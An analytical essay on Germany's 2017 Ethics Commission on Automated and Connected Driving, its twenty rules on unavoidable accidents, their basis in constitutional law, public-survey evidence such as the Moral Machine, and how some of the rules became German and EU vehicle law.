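# Germany's ethics commission on automated driving as a precedent for governments writing values into AI

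## The 2017 Ethics Commission and its twenty rules

Alexander Dobrindt, then Germany's federal minister of transport and digital infrastructure, appointed fourteen experts to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. The commission first met in September 2016 and issued a report with twenty ethical rules for self-driving vehicles in June 2017. Christoph Luetge, a member of the commission, found few if any earlier cases of a broadly composed, independent committee writing an ethics code for such cars before the regulation itself (*The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving*, 2017). Parts of the code became binding German law in 2021.

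ITAS's *Ethics committee on automated driving* (2016), a notice from the Karlsruhe research institute of another member, Armin Grunwald, put the problem this way: "What should automated vehicles do if they are involved in an accident?" A human driver reacts on the spot, but software follows instructions that somebody wrote long before, so the minister was asking both what engineers should tell the vehicle to protect and who should decide that. Answering the first question is value specification, which means stating in advance which interests a machine must protect, in what order, and what it must not consider.

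A self-driving car detects its surroundings with cameras and other sensors, finds its position on a digital map, and steers and brakes along a path that it keeps recalculating. The commission concentrated on the top two of the German car industry's five levels of automation, neither of which was on the market in 2017. At Level 4, the driver can hand over all of the driving under defined conditions, such as a type of road and a range of speeds. At Level 5, the car drives itself on every road and at any speed.

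### Mandate and members

The final report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), from Dobrindt's ministry (BMVI), gives the commission's brief as "to develop the necessary ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving". The minister already had some answers. Brown's *Germany Outlines Three Laws of Robotics for Self-Driving Cars* reports that Dobrindt told a business magazine that cars must damage property rather than injure people, that they must not classify people by size or age, and that the manufacturer is liable if something happens. He told the newspaper Bild that the first two must guide the commission's work, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Transport ministry commission to determine ethical principles of automated driving* (2018). All three appear in some form in the twenty rules. The commission described its work as independent and free, and a panel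 with so many constitutional lawyers could well have reached the first two on its own.

Udo Di Fabio, a professor of public law and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. It included three more lawyers: Dirk Heckmann, a member of Bavaria's constitutional court; Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law; and Kay Nehm, a former federal public prosecutor. Matthias Lutz-Bachmann came from philosophy, Luetge from business ethics and Grunwald from technology assessment, while Manfred Broy and Henning Kagermann came from computing and engineering. Anton Losinger was an auxiliary bishop of Augsburg, Klaus Müller chaired the federation of consumer organisations, and August Markl was president of the motoring club ADAC. The other two members came from carmakers. Renata Jungo Brüngger was on Daimler's board, and Ulrich Eichhorn was head of research and development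 at VW.

Five working groups covered unavoidable harm, data, human-machine interaction, ethical questions beyond road traffic, and responsibility for software and infrastructure. The full commission met five times at the ministry in Berlin, and its members rode in experimental cars from several manufacturers. In January 2017 they heard nine outside speakers at a single hearing. The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin spoke about dilemmas in which every option open to the vehicle causes serious harm, and Joachim Damasky spoke for the carmakers' association.

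This membership lent the rules authority. A former constitutional judge could tell the government with some credibility what a statute would have to respect, and manufacturers who had helped draft a rule would find it awkward to call it unworkable later. But the manufacturers' seats also invite suspicion, because rules 10 and 11 deal with their own liability. Rule 11 does place demands on them, requiring them to keep monitoring systems they have already delivered and to improve them where reasonable. However, the commission added in its commentary that a manufacturer who has done everything reasonable to minimise the risk faces no special liability for a death, and compared the case to an airbag that inflates wrongly. The commentary does not attribute positions to individual members, so outsiders cannot tell who argued for what.

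The commission's account of its procedure mentions no public consultation. The panel included no organisation specifically for pedestrians or cyclists, the road users most vulnerable to being killed by a car. Rule 12 gives the public a right to information about the technology, but not a say in it. Experts who later reported to the European Commission on the same subject went further, asking for vehicle design to result from deliberation with "relevant stakeholders and the wider public" (quoted in *What should AI see?*, 2022).

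### Human dignity and the hijacked aircraft

The commission started from constitutional law in its treatment of human life. Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, makes human dignity inviolable and obliges the state to protect it. Article 2 guarantees the right to life, which parliament may restrict by statute, but not in a way that violates dignity. In a case about aircraft, the Federal Constitutional Court worked out what this means for killing some people to save others.

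On 5 January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small plane, circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The authorities cleared the city centre. The man, who turned out to be confused and acting alone, landed after he got what he wanted. After this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament passed the Aviation Security Act of January 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces, on the defence minister's order and as a last resort, to shoot down a plane that someone intended to use to kill people. Six frequent flyers, including four lawyers and a flight captain, filed a constitutional complaint against this provision.

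The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck down the provision on two grounds. First, the constitution lets the armed forces help in a disaster, but not with military weapons. Second, the judges held that shooting down a hijacked plane would violate the dignity of its passengers and crew, who can do nothing about their position. The state would be using their deaths as a means of saving others, treating them as "mere objects" of its rescue operation.

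They then took up the arguments on the other side. They called the idea that passengers consent to this when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". It makes no difference that the passengers will die soon anyway, because the constitution protects a life however short its remaining span, and in any case nobody on the ground could be sure that they were doomed. The state has a duty to protect the people below, but it may use only constitutional means. Dignity was no obstacle where the plane carried only attackers, since attackers are responsible for what they have set in motion and can stop at any time.

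The judges decided what a statute may authorise in advance. They expressly left open how criminal law should treat an order that someone gave anyway. The ruling therefore bears directly on value specification, which also settles matters in advance.

In the BMVI report, the commission followed the court's 2006 ruling. It acknowledged that constitutional lawyers and philosophers dispute the ruling, but held that lawmakers should observe it anyway. The commission found it harder to decide whether the ruling applies to cars. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview by his university, TUM, Luetge recalled "much debate in the commission" over whether a car may take the number of victims into account. He said the members concluded that general programming to reduce casualties can be justifiable. He saw no conflict with the ruling because the people on the plane can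 be identified, whereas a programmer works before anyone knows who the victims will be. The report is more cautiously worded than the interview, and the members reached no consensus on some of these cases.

### What the rules regulate

The twenty rules form a single numbered list. By subject they fall into six groups.

| Subject | Rules | Who mainly has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and conditions for licensing | 1, 2, 3, 14, 18 | Licensing authorities, manufacturers |
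| Freedom and limits on compulsion | 4, 6, 13 | Legislature |
| Preventing accidents, and behaviour in them | 5, 7, 8, 9 | Manufacturers, through design and programming |
| Responsibility, handover and logging | 10, 11, 16, 17, 19 | Manufacturers, operators, courts |
| Data | 15 | Vehicle users, companies that want their data |
| Public information and driver training | 12, 20 | Public bodies, driving instructors |

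Rule 2 lets authorities license automated driving only if it promises to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. Under rule 3, accidents that technology cannot prevent are acceptable if that balance is positive. Traffic Technology Today quoted Di Fabio as saying that the guidelines "will make it possible to approve automated driving systems". On the day of the commission's first meeting, Grunwald had argued for this emphasis on overall harm. In statements collected in Science Media Center's *Automatisiertes Fahren* (2016), he pointed out that ordinary traffic killed about 3,500 people a year in Germany, and argued that the ethical problem lay far more in those deaths than in rare borderline cases.

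However, total deaths can fall even as deaths rise among one group of road users. Hermann Winner, a professor of automotive engineering in Darmstadt, raised this possibility in the same collection and thought the facts needed to judge it would come only after the cars were on the road. The commission also left open how much safer than a human driver a system must be before society accepts it.

Under rule 6, introducing automated systems may be an ethical duty if they limit harm, but a law compelling people to use them is "ethically questionable" because it could degrade a person to "a mere network element". The phrase resembles the court's "mere objects". Luetge concluded from this that a driver must be able to switch the automation off, even though engineers had told the commission that human intervention makes driving less safe. The commission even counted an aggressive driving style among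 the unreasonable choices that autonomous people are free to make. That is a weak example, since an aggressive driver also endangers others, and rule 4 itself balances freedom against other people's safety.

Under rule 10, accountability in automated driving shifts from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. Rule 11 applies the ordinary principles of product liability to damage that an active system causes. Courts can apply these rules only if they know whether the person or the system was driving, so rule 16 requires a clear division of control at every moment and a stored record of each handover. Luetge compared the record to a black box. Rule 15 lets the vehicle's keepers and users decide whether to pass on their data, and adds that the choice is voluntary only if they have serious alternatives.

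Most of the twenty rules bind people and institutions. On a strict count, only rules 5, 7 and 9 specify values for the machine. Rule 5 calls for defensive driving that spares vulnerable road users, and rules 7 and 9 deal with accidents that the car can no longer avoid. Rule 8 concerns choices that the commission thought no one could program in an ethically indisputable way. Rule 19 requires the vehicle to bring itself to a safe condition in an emergency, but it doesn't rank any interests.

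Engineers noticed that the rules gave programmers little guidance. In 2016 Andreas Reschka of the technical university in Braunschweig had suggested that the commission name the values at stake in everyday driving, such as safety, efficiency, comfort and obedience to the law, and say how to weight them. The twenty rules put human safety first but don't say how to weight the rest. Winner said in Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* (2017) that hardly any concrete programming guidelines follow from the rules. He thought the report satisfied a widespread wish that engineers should not decide alone on life and death. His criticism is fair as a point about engineering, though much of the list was never aimed at programmers.

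### The paternalism worry

The commission had doubts about prescribing values. Its members imagined a driver on a hillside road who finds children playing ahead. In an ordinary car, the driver can go over the cliff or risk killing the children. In a highly automated car, a programmer or a machine that has taught itself makes that choice in the abstract. Even if the programmer picks what most people would call the right course, somebody else has decided that this driver will die, and people would no longer govern themselves in matters of life and death. The commission saw in this "the danger of the state acting in a very paternalistic manner" by prescribing a "correct" ethical choice through the programming. It called for a critical view of any such development but did not reject it.

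The worry fits poorly with rules 7 and 9, which are also prescriptive. And if the state set no rules, the choice would not return to the driver, because somebody at a car company would still write the code. In an interview, Luetge said of a nearly identical case that programmers may not decide to sacrifice the driver, and that the car should simply brake as hard as it can. When asked what would happen if manufacturers made different choices, he proposed that a neutral body keep a catalogue of scenarios with standards for all. This would add to the central prescription that his own commission had warned against. The objection is strongest against a detailed code that specifies whom the car should sacrifice, and much weaker against a few general priorities and prohibitions.

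### The action plan of August 2017

The cabinet adopted an action plan on 23 August 2017, according to *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* (2017), a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. This was only nine weeks after Dobrindt and Di Fabio had presented the report. In the text that went to parliament, the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2017) welcomed the commission's results and promised seven measures. It would keep road traffic law under review, balance data protection against safety and innovation, and pursue international standards based on the guidelines. It would also continue the public dialogue and assure people that nobody may force them to use automated systems. A neutral body, still to be named, would receive a catalogue of driving scenarios, and research on dilemma situations would continue, with a public institution alongside.

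Progress on the last two tasks was slow. The Bundesregierung (2020) told Green members of parliament in February 2020 that it had given both to the Federal Highway Research Institute, whose findings would help to judge whether the law needed changing at all.

The seventh measure went furthest. The government committed to advancing a legal framework for programming that would make the commission's principles for unavoidable accidents binding, and it named three of them. Vehicles must avoid such situations as far as possible, preventing injury to people always comes before preventing damage to property, and no one may grade people by personal characteristics. The last two are the ones Dobrindt had announced to the press. The commission's ban on offsetting (counting human lives against each other) is not among the three, though it appears earlier in the paper, in the government's summary of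 the report.

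## The rules for unavoidable accidents

Rules 7, 8 and 9 apply when careful driving has failed and a collision is unavoidable. They clearly require the car to hit a dog rather than a child and forbid it to choose a victim because he is old. The commission recorded that its members disagreed about whether the car may kill one person to spare three, and it gave arguments for both answers.

### People before animals and property

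Under rule 7, manufacturers must program a car, as far as the technology allows, to accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person. This applies even when the injury would not be fatal, so the car should wreck an empty parked van to save a cyclist from a broken wrist. The commentary in the BMVI report adds that where no person is in danger, highly developed animals come before simple damage to property, because they are sentient. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, expects hardly anyone to object to putting people first, except perhaps critics who reject any moral preference for our own species.

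The commission recognised that damage to property can hurt people later, for instance if a car hits a road tanker and spills its oil, or if a crash cuts off a big city's electricity. To minimise injuries in every case, the software would have to forecast such consequences and count the people they harm, which engineers could not make it do in 2017. The commission therefore kept the simple ranking of people above property, which engineers could build and which promised to prevent the most harm in most cases. It tied the ranking to consequences that someone can assess, so the tanker is an exception in principle, but the commission gave programmers no instructions for recognising such exceptions.

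The commission sensibly accepted a rule that it knew would sometimes give the wrong answer, because a machine can follow it. It was much less willing to accept such a rule when the choice was between human lives.

The ranking also affects software that runs long before any crash. *What should AI see?* applies rules 7 and 9 to the system that classifies what the car's sensors detect. Its designers must decide how serious each possible misclassification is, and rule 7 presumably makes it worse to overlook a person than a dog.

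### Judging a driver and programming a car

Rule 8 deals with genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. The commission held that nobody can standardise these clearly or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable", because too much depends on the particular situation and the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it. It also pointed out that under German criminal law, a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may still find that he is not to blame. The court decides this after the event, when it can consider how little time he had and what he could see. A programmer decides in advance, for all cases at once and without that time pressure, so a rule that excused every such killing would amount to permission.

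Rule 8 doesn't specify what a car should do in a dilemma. The car will do something regardless, and if its manufacturer never considered dilemmas, it may just brake in its lane. The commission wanted an independent public agency to study such accidents systematically.

Kirchmair uses the same distinction to explain why the famous thought experiments offer less guidance than they seem to. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can no longer stop but can still steer, with people ahead of him and on both sides, so that somebody dies whichever way he turns. Kohler asked whether a court could punish him and answered "certainly not". In 1951 the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a runaway freight car heading for a passenger train. A railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers, as he knew it would. Welzel held that the official was not culpable.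 Both men were asking how to judge one person afterwards, whereas a programmer's task is much closer to writing an instruction for every railway official on the network.

Philippa Foot introduced the runaway tram in a 1967 article about abortion. The driver can steer towards five workmen or towards one, and Foot thought he was permitted to steer towards the one. He will kill somebody on either track, so the duty not to kill applies to both. She was arguing that this duty is stronger than the duty to help people. Judith Jarvis Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander at the switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody and merely fails to help the five, so on Foot's account he should leave the switch alone. Most people think he may turn it, yet they also think that nobody may push a fat man off a bridge to stop the tram, although the numbers are the same. Thomson's "trolley problem"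 is how to explain that difference. She and Foot took the verdicts as given and looked for the principle behind them, so the switch case should not be read as a finding that cars should swerve.

Kirchmair accuses the commission of confusing these debates, because its report says lawyers know Welzel's case as the "trolley problem". This is partly a translation error. The German original, which the German government sent to parliament with its action plan, uses the correct name, "Weichensteller-Fall" (the pointsman's case). A page later, though, the German text uses both names interchangeably. The confusion did little harm, since rule 8 contains the warning Kirchmair wants lawmakers to heed.

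### Three lives against one

Suppose a car cannot stop. If it stays in its lane it will kill three people, and if it swerves it will kill one.

The four sentences of rule 9 support different answers in this case. The first prohibits any distinction by personal characteristics, so if the three are pensioners and the one is a child, the software must ignore that. The second prohibits offsetting victims against one another, which counts against swerving. The third allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable", which counts in favour of swerving. Under the fourth, people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't. The car therefore may not swerve if the three are its own passengers, about to hit a wall, and the one is a pedestrian. If all four are pedestrians, the fourth sentence favours neither side.

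In section 1.6 of the commentary, the commission tried to reconcile the second and third sentences. Like Luetge, it distinguished programming a car from shooting down the hijacked aircraft in the 2006 ruling, because the victims are still unknown when the car is programmed. It argued that a program that reduces the risk to every road user equally is in the interest even of the people it later kills. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which makes everybody safer but harms a few people whom no one can identify beforehand.

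In this argument, someone who is equally likely to be any of the four people has a 3/4 chance of dying if the car stays in its lane and a 1/4 chance if it swerves, so before the accident that person should want a car that swerves.

But people are not equally likely to be any of the four pedestrians. Let *q* be the chance that a particular person caught up in this accident is in the group of three. Staying in lane kills that person with probability *q* and swerving with probability 1 − *q*, so swerving is the better policy only for people whose *q* is above 1/2. For somebody who usually walks alone, *q* might be 1/5, so swerving would raise the risk of death from 1/5 to 4/5. Swerving to spare the larger group is still worse for that person if we include accidents in which the car starts out heading for the lone pedestrian. If the car is equally likely to head for either side, never swerving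 gives everyone a 1/2 chance of dying, while always sparing the larger group leaves the solitary walker's risk at 4/5.

The commission's condition was that the risk must fall for every road user "in equal measure", but for this walker it rises. The walker probably still gains from automated driving as a whole, because there will be fewer accidents, but a car that never swerves would bring the same gain. The vaccination analogy is also weak, because vaccination laws can exempt people with a known medical reason to avoid the vaccine, whereas a car cannot exempt people who like to walk alone.

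The commission made this argument but refused to draw the obvious conclusion from it. It held that killing or seriously injuring people remains wrong "without exception" and that no individual owes it to others to die for them. In the next paragraph, however, it allowed that where several lives are already in immediate danger, it may be reasonable to demand the course in which the fewest people die. The members had not finished discussing this point or fully agreed on it, and they asked for further research. Kirchmair finds this sequence confusing, with good reason.

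People close to the commission interpreted rule 9 differently. The German government treated the bans as fixed limits, so a manufacturer may reduce the number of injuries only within them. That would permit earlier braking but apparently not the swerve. Luetge sounded more permissive in his interview with TUM, but he said that a car that could merely graze several people should not kill one person instead, a qualification that rule 9 lacks. A program that counted only the number of injuries, as the rule's third sentence literally suggests, would kill the one person.

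### Hilgendorf's lesser wrong

Eric Hilgendorf, who chaired the working group on unavoidable harm, had worked through almost the same case in a chapter the report cites (Hilgendorf 2017, in *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität*). In his example, three people lie badly injured on the road after a crash, and a fourth has reached the roadside and is leaning against a post. An approaching car can run over the three or swerve into the fourth.

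German criminal law justifies harming someone in an emergency only if the interest saved substantially outweighs the interest sacrificed. Hilgendorf holds that neither three lives nor 100,000 outweigh one. Killing an innocent person therefore always remains unlawful, although a court may excuse the human being who did it.

He is equally firm that the number of deaths matters. He imagines a "Bavaria-friendly" algorithm that kills as few people as possible south of the river Main and as many as possible north of it. Anyone who thinks one death is legally no different from many would have no grounds to object to this algorithm. In his solution, each killing is a wrong, several killings are a greater wrong, and the law must require as few deaths as possible.

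In the case of three against one, Hilgendorf would keep the car in its lane rather than send it into the man at the post. Only the three were in danger to begin with, and a swerve would save them by taking away the fourth man's chance of survival. Hilgendorf thinks the duty to minimise deaths applies only among people who were equally endangered from the start. His example is three children who jump in front of a car in a narrow street. Going straight ahead hits all of them, steering right hits two and steering left hits one, so the car must steer left. His view is very close to the commission's paragraph about lives already under immediate threat, and it offers a way to read section 1.6 without contradiction.

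The children are an easy case, however, because the child the car hits would have fared no better if it had driven straight on. Hilgendorf also discusses a harder case, in which the captain of a crashing airliner can come down on a crowded district or a nearly empty one. He thinks the captain has a legal duty to choose the nearly empty one, even though the few people living there would otherwise have survived. He explains this by treating everyone below as equally endangered while the plane is still far away. But an automated car continually recalculates its path, so whom it was "heading for" depends on when one looks. If the captain may consider how many people are on the ground, a car that detects the danger early enough could perhaps do the same with pedestrians.

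Kirchmair goes further and suggests treating all road users as one community of danger. He invokes John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a way of choosing fair rules by imagining that people don't know their own position in society. Behind the veil, nobody knows whether they will be in the larger or the smaller group, so everyone would prefer the car that spares more people. This answers the objection about the solitary walker only by assuming that she doesn't know her own habits. The main dispute is whether a legislator may ignore such knowledge. Kirchmair adds that the alternatives also need defending, because a ban on swerving lets the larger group die and a random choice leads to more deaths over time than a rule of saving the most people.

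His technical point is harder to dispute. A car compares rough probabilities of hitting people, not certain deaths, and it may be able to count people long before it can predict who would survive. Shooting down a passenger plane is therefore a poor model for a traffic accident. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a more suitable proposal, that engineers should spread risk fairly among all road users and write no special rules about whom to sacrifice. This shifts attention to ordinary driving, such as how much room a car leaves when it overtakes a cyclist. Somebody must also define a fair share of risk, which the commission did not attempt beyond its phrase "in equal measure".

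### The Moral Machine experiment

While lawyers argued about dignity, psychologists asked the public what a car should do in an unavoidable accident. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, found that participants thought it most moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save a greater number of pedestrians, even when they imagined their own child in the car. But *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) recounts that they did not want to travel in such a car or have a law that required the sacrifice.

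Members of the same group then built the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a car with failed brakes and asked whether it should stay on course or swerve. Each visitor was offered 13 scenarios, with characters who differed in age, sex, fitness and social status. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018. The site had recorded almost 40 million decisions, according to *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* puts the number of respondents at 1.3 million, from 233 countries and territories, while Kirchmair puts it at more than two million.

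*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate human answers, reproduces one of these dilemmas. If the car stays on course, it kills a woman, a boy and a girl on a pedestrian crossing. If it swerves into a concrete barrier, it kills its passengers, a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman. Three people die either way, so the options differ mainly in the victims' ages and where they are. Rule 9 forbids the software to consider age. The rule's last sentence seems to protect the pedestrians, since the danger comes from the passengers' car. But the commission also wrote that nobody may impose on a car's user a duty to die for others, so even this case has no clear answer under the German rules.

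*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* summarises the strongest preferences worldwide as sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for humans agrees with rule 7. The preference for saving more lives is hard to reconcile with the ban on offsetting, and the preference for the young contradicts rule 9.

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that the Moral Machine's design had produced some of these results. Respondents had to choose which side to kill, so they could not refuse to discriminate. When Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both sides equally, most people chose it where the two sides differed in age, sex or status. The preference for saving more lives remained, as Kirchmair points out. The first sentence of rule 9 thus has far more public support than the Moral Machine suggested, and public opinion conflicts with the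 rules mainly over whether to save the greater number.

Other experiments had similar results, with some complications. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), people driving a virtual car mostly made utilitarian choices. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* compared lay opinion with the commission's protection of uninvolved people. With one passenger against one pedestrian, most participants sacrificed the passenger, as the commission would. As the number of passengers rose, participants shifted towards sacrificing the pedestrian, including those asked to take the pedestrian's point of view. However, *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* also describes a survey in which people wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not that led to the best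 outcome. Luetge gives roughly the same answer, which was not an option in the Moral Machine.

### Should public preferences bind a commission?

Kirchmair thinks an ethics commission should take such findings seriously, because people have to accept automated cars on their roads and because he doubts that morality exists only in the "ivory tower" of ethical theory. There is also a democratic argument that fourteen appointed experts have no obvious authority to overrule a preference that studies repeatedly find, especially on a point where the experts could not agree.

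One argument against basing the rules on public surveys is that the answers are poor evidence. Visitors to the Moral Machine were volunteers, and a choice between two pictures reveals little about what someone would accept as law. Bonnefon's respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but wanted to ride in cars that would protect them. Foot and Thomson had shown decades earlier that a small change in a story can reverse people's verdict even when the number of lives at stake stays the same. According to Kirchmair, Bonnefon has explained that the team included personal characteristics partly to show how dangerous it would be to rely on lay intuition alone. A constitution also guarantees equal dignity so that it doesn't depend on a vote, so Germany would have to reject a rule to hit old people first even if a reliable survey found a majority for it.

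On 17 October 2016, in the commission's first weeks, German television viewers watched a film of Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror*, about a soldier who shoots down a hijacked passenger plane. About 86 per cent then voted to acquit him, according to press reports that Hilgendorf cites. The viewers were judging one man after the event, and Hilgendorf too thinks that the law may excuse someone in that position. They were not asked whether parliament should authorise such killings in advance, so the vote does not show that they rejected the 2006 ruling.

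Researchers mostly claim a modest role for their surveys. *How does the method change what we measure?* says that surveys are useful for showing where intuition departs from regulation, but that they don't provide a blueprint for cars. *Goodness behind a wheel*, which tests moral judgement in realistic traffic simulations, describes a "hybrid" method that combines lay intuitions with expert judgement. This method would suit the German rules reasonably well. The constitution gives the commission a firm answer on age and sex, and most people seem to share it when surveys let them give it. The surveys deserve more weight on the number of people at risk, because the commission had no agreed position on that question.

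## From ethics report to binding vehicle law

The Autonomous Driving Act came into force in July 2021, four years after the commission reported. It added sections to the Road Traffic Act (StVG) that allow vehicles to operate without a driver, but only in areas that an authority has approved. The government had published its draft in February 2021, and Kirchmair notes that it became law almost unchanged.

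### Three requirements in section 1e

The rules on accidents are in section 1e(2), number 2. Under the official text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), whose latest amendment dates from May 2026, every driverless vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

- (a) It must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- (b) If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, such as a person's life or somebody's property, it must consider how important each one is, and human life comes first.
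- (c) If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weight those lives further by personal characteristics.

These are essentially the three principles that the government's action plan of August 2017 had promised to make binding. The wording is a little narrower than the commission's. Rule 7 put preventing any injury to a person above preventing damage to property, whereas (b) expressly ranks only human life. A court would surely conclude that a car should hit an empty van rather than break a cyclist's wrist, but it would have to infer this from the "importance" of health and property. Requirement (c) covers only danger to life, so it does not literally apply to a car that will break either an old man's leg or a child's.

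Parliament also left "personal characteristics" undefined, though rule 9 had given age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples. In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) ask whether a car may hit a jaywalker, who may well be a small child, rather than a pedestrian who is obeying the law. (Lütge is the commission member Christoph Luetge.) They doubt that obeying the law on one occasion is a characteristic like age or ethnicity. If it is not, (c) doesn't protect the jaywalker.

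The three requirements apply only to vehicles that need no driver. Sections 1a and 1b, which govern cars whose driver must be ready to take over, contain no similar requirements. Those sections cover the Mercedes S-Class system that the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approved in December 2021. Police, military and rescue vehicles may depart from the technical requirements where their work makes this strictly necessary, and the KBA can exempt test vehicles from section 1e.

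Other parts of section 1e(2) also specify values, and they will probably matter more often because they cover situations far more ordinary than a choice between two deaths. A vehicle that could continue its journey only by breaking traffic law must stop in a safe place and propose possible manoeuvres to its technical supervisor, a person who can approve manoeuvres or switch the system off. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, the vehicle must refuse and stop safely, so German law puts people's safety above a human command.

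### What parliament left out

The Act neither includes rule 9's ban on offsetting nor requires a car to save the greater number. If a car must either kill three pedestrians or swerve and kill one, requirement (b) doesn't settle the choice, because life is at stake on both sides, and (c) excludes only some reasons for choosing. Requirement (a) favours fewer deaths, but it's a general aim and doesn't mention killing one person to save others.

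Kirchmair suspects that parliament avoided the question because the commission itself had been divided. Kriebitz and colleagues think it plausible that the Act implicitly follows the constitutional case law against offsetting, but they still want a clear statement for developers. Their reading is reasonable, since any court would interpret the statute in light of the constitution. But the 2006 ruling concerned soldiers whom the state had authorised to shoot, and applying it to a manufacturer's software under a statute that doesn't mention numbers is a further step.

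The transport ministry filled in some details the following year with the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance on approving and operating driverless vehicles. It requires a car to avoid collisions by emergency braking, or by swerving where this endangers nobody else. A car therefore has no duty under this provision to swerve into one pedestrian to miss three. But the ordinance also requires the car to weigh the risks to all affected interests and carry out a manoeuvre that fits the result. If that weighing includes the number of people, it could favour swerving into the one pedestrian.

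The ordinance is clearer about passengers. If a car can save its occupants only by endangering people outside, it may not treat protecting those people as less important. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule". In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes, had told *Car and Driver* that an automated car should save the people inside it, because those were the lives it could be sure of saving. Daimler then denied that it had decided in favour of occupants.

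This rule is weaker than the last sentence of rule 9, which forbade sacrificing uninvolved people. The ordinance treats people inside and outside the car equally, so it bars a manufacturer from selling a car that always protects its buyer, but it does not give pedestrians priority.

### The same rules in EU type approval

Six weeks after the German ordinance, very similar rules appeared in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs type approval for fully automated vehicles. Annex II requires the driving system to give human life the highest priority. Point 2.1.1.1 forbids "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" when the system cannot avoid a risk to one life or another. Under point 2.1.1.2, the system must not prioritize protecting people inside the vehicle over protecting those outside.

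The EU text calls such a situation an "unavoidable alternative risk to human life". The phrase is odd in English but translates the German almost literally, so the drafters very probably worked from the German rules. Like those rules, the EU text includes neither a ban on offsetting nor a duty to save the greater number.

According to Kirchmair, an expert group appointed by the European Commission declined in September 2020 to fix the outcome of every possible dilemma and recommended involving the public in finding answers. It also doubted that a car could easily switch from ordinary risk reduction to a special dilemma mode. The regulation does leave most outcomes open, but the public had little part in it. The Commission adopted it as an implementing regulation, in line with the opinion of a technical committee on motor vehicles, so no parliament voted on the two sentences that now bind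 manufacturers in every member state. The Commission's interpretation documents of 2024 and 2025 do not seem to explain those sentences.

The March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, leaves Annex II unchanged. It mainly adds rules for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. Such a car must still satisfy the value rules in Annex II, and must also avoid every collision with anyone or anything that crosses its path. Regulators could demand this because the speed is so low, and this requirement makes a ranking of victims largely unnecessary. The amendment is also a step towards allowing unlimited production of cars with valet parking, while other driverless models remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year.

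In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a regulation on automated driving systems. It may eventually give manufacturers another route to German roads, because section 1e(1) accepts EU type approval and comparable approvals under other rules that apply in Germany. But that paragraph also requires every vehicle to meet the conditions of section 1e(2). On that wording, a manufacturer with a UN approval would still have to follow the German value rules, whether or not the UN regulation has any of its own.

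### A two per cent risk against three of one per cent

Engineers work with probabilities, so small risks test these rules better than certain deaths do. Suppose a driverless car can take only two paths. Path A gives its one occupant a 2% risk of death, and path B gives each of three cyclists a 1% risk.

| Path | People at risk | Expected deaths | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One occupant | 0.02 | 2% |
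| B | Three cyclists | 0.03 | 1% |

In 10,000 such encounters, choosing A would kill about 200 occupants and choosing B about 300 cyclists, so a program that minimises total risk chooses A. A program that minimises the highest risk to any one person chooses B, because nobody then faces a risk above 1%.

Neither program uses personal characteristics or puts occupants first. If the people inside and outside the vehicle change places, so that a lone cyclist faces the 2% risk on path A and three occupants face 1% each on path B, both programs make the same choices as before. Both therefore satisfy requirement (c) and the Mercedes rule.

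The duty to reduce harm, on its most natural reading, favours A because A leads to fewer expected deaths. But the Act doesn't define how to measure harm, and a manufacturer who chose B could argue that it had reduced the worst danger anyone faced. That argument weakens as the group grows. With fifty cyclists at 1% each, the second program would still choose B and accept 0.5 expected deaths rather than 0.02, which is hard to call reducing harm. Requirement (a) seems to exclude extreme versions of the second program but doesn't clearly decide the case of three cyclists.

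The more detailed rules don't settle it either. The EU regulation says that a car's strategy "should" take the vulnerability of road users into account, which favours the cyclists. But the 1% estimate presumably already reflects their lack of protective bodywork, so giving them extra weight would count this twice. The German ordinance requires swerving only where it endangers nobody else, so the answer may depend on which path the car was already following. That is unclear when a car keeps recalculating its path, as it is with Hilgendorf's crashing airliner. The ordinance also sets no threshold at which a small risk becomes a danger to life, although every overtaking manoeuvre carries some risk.

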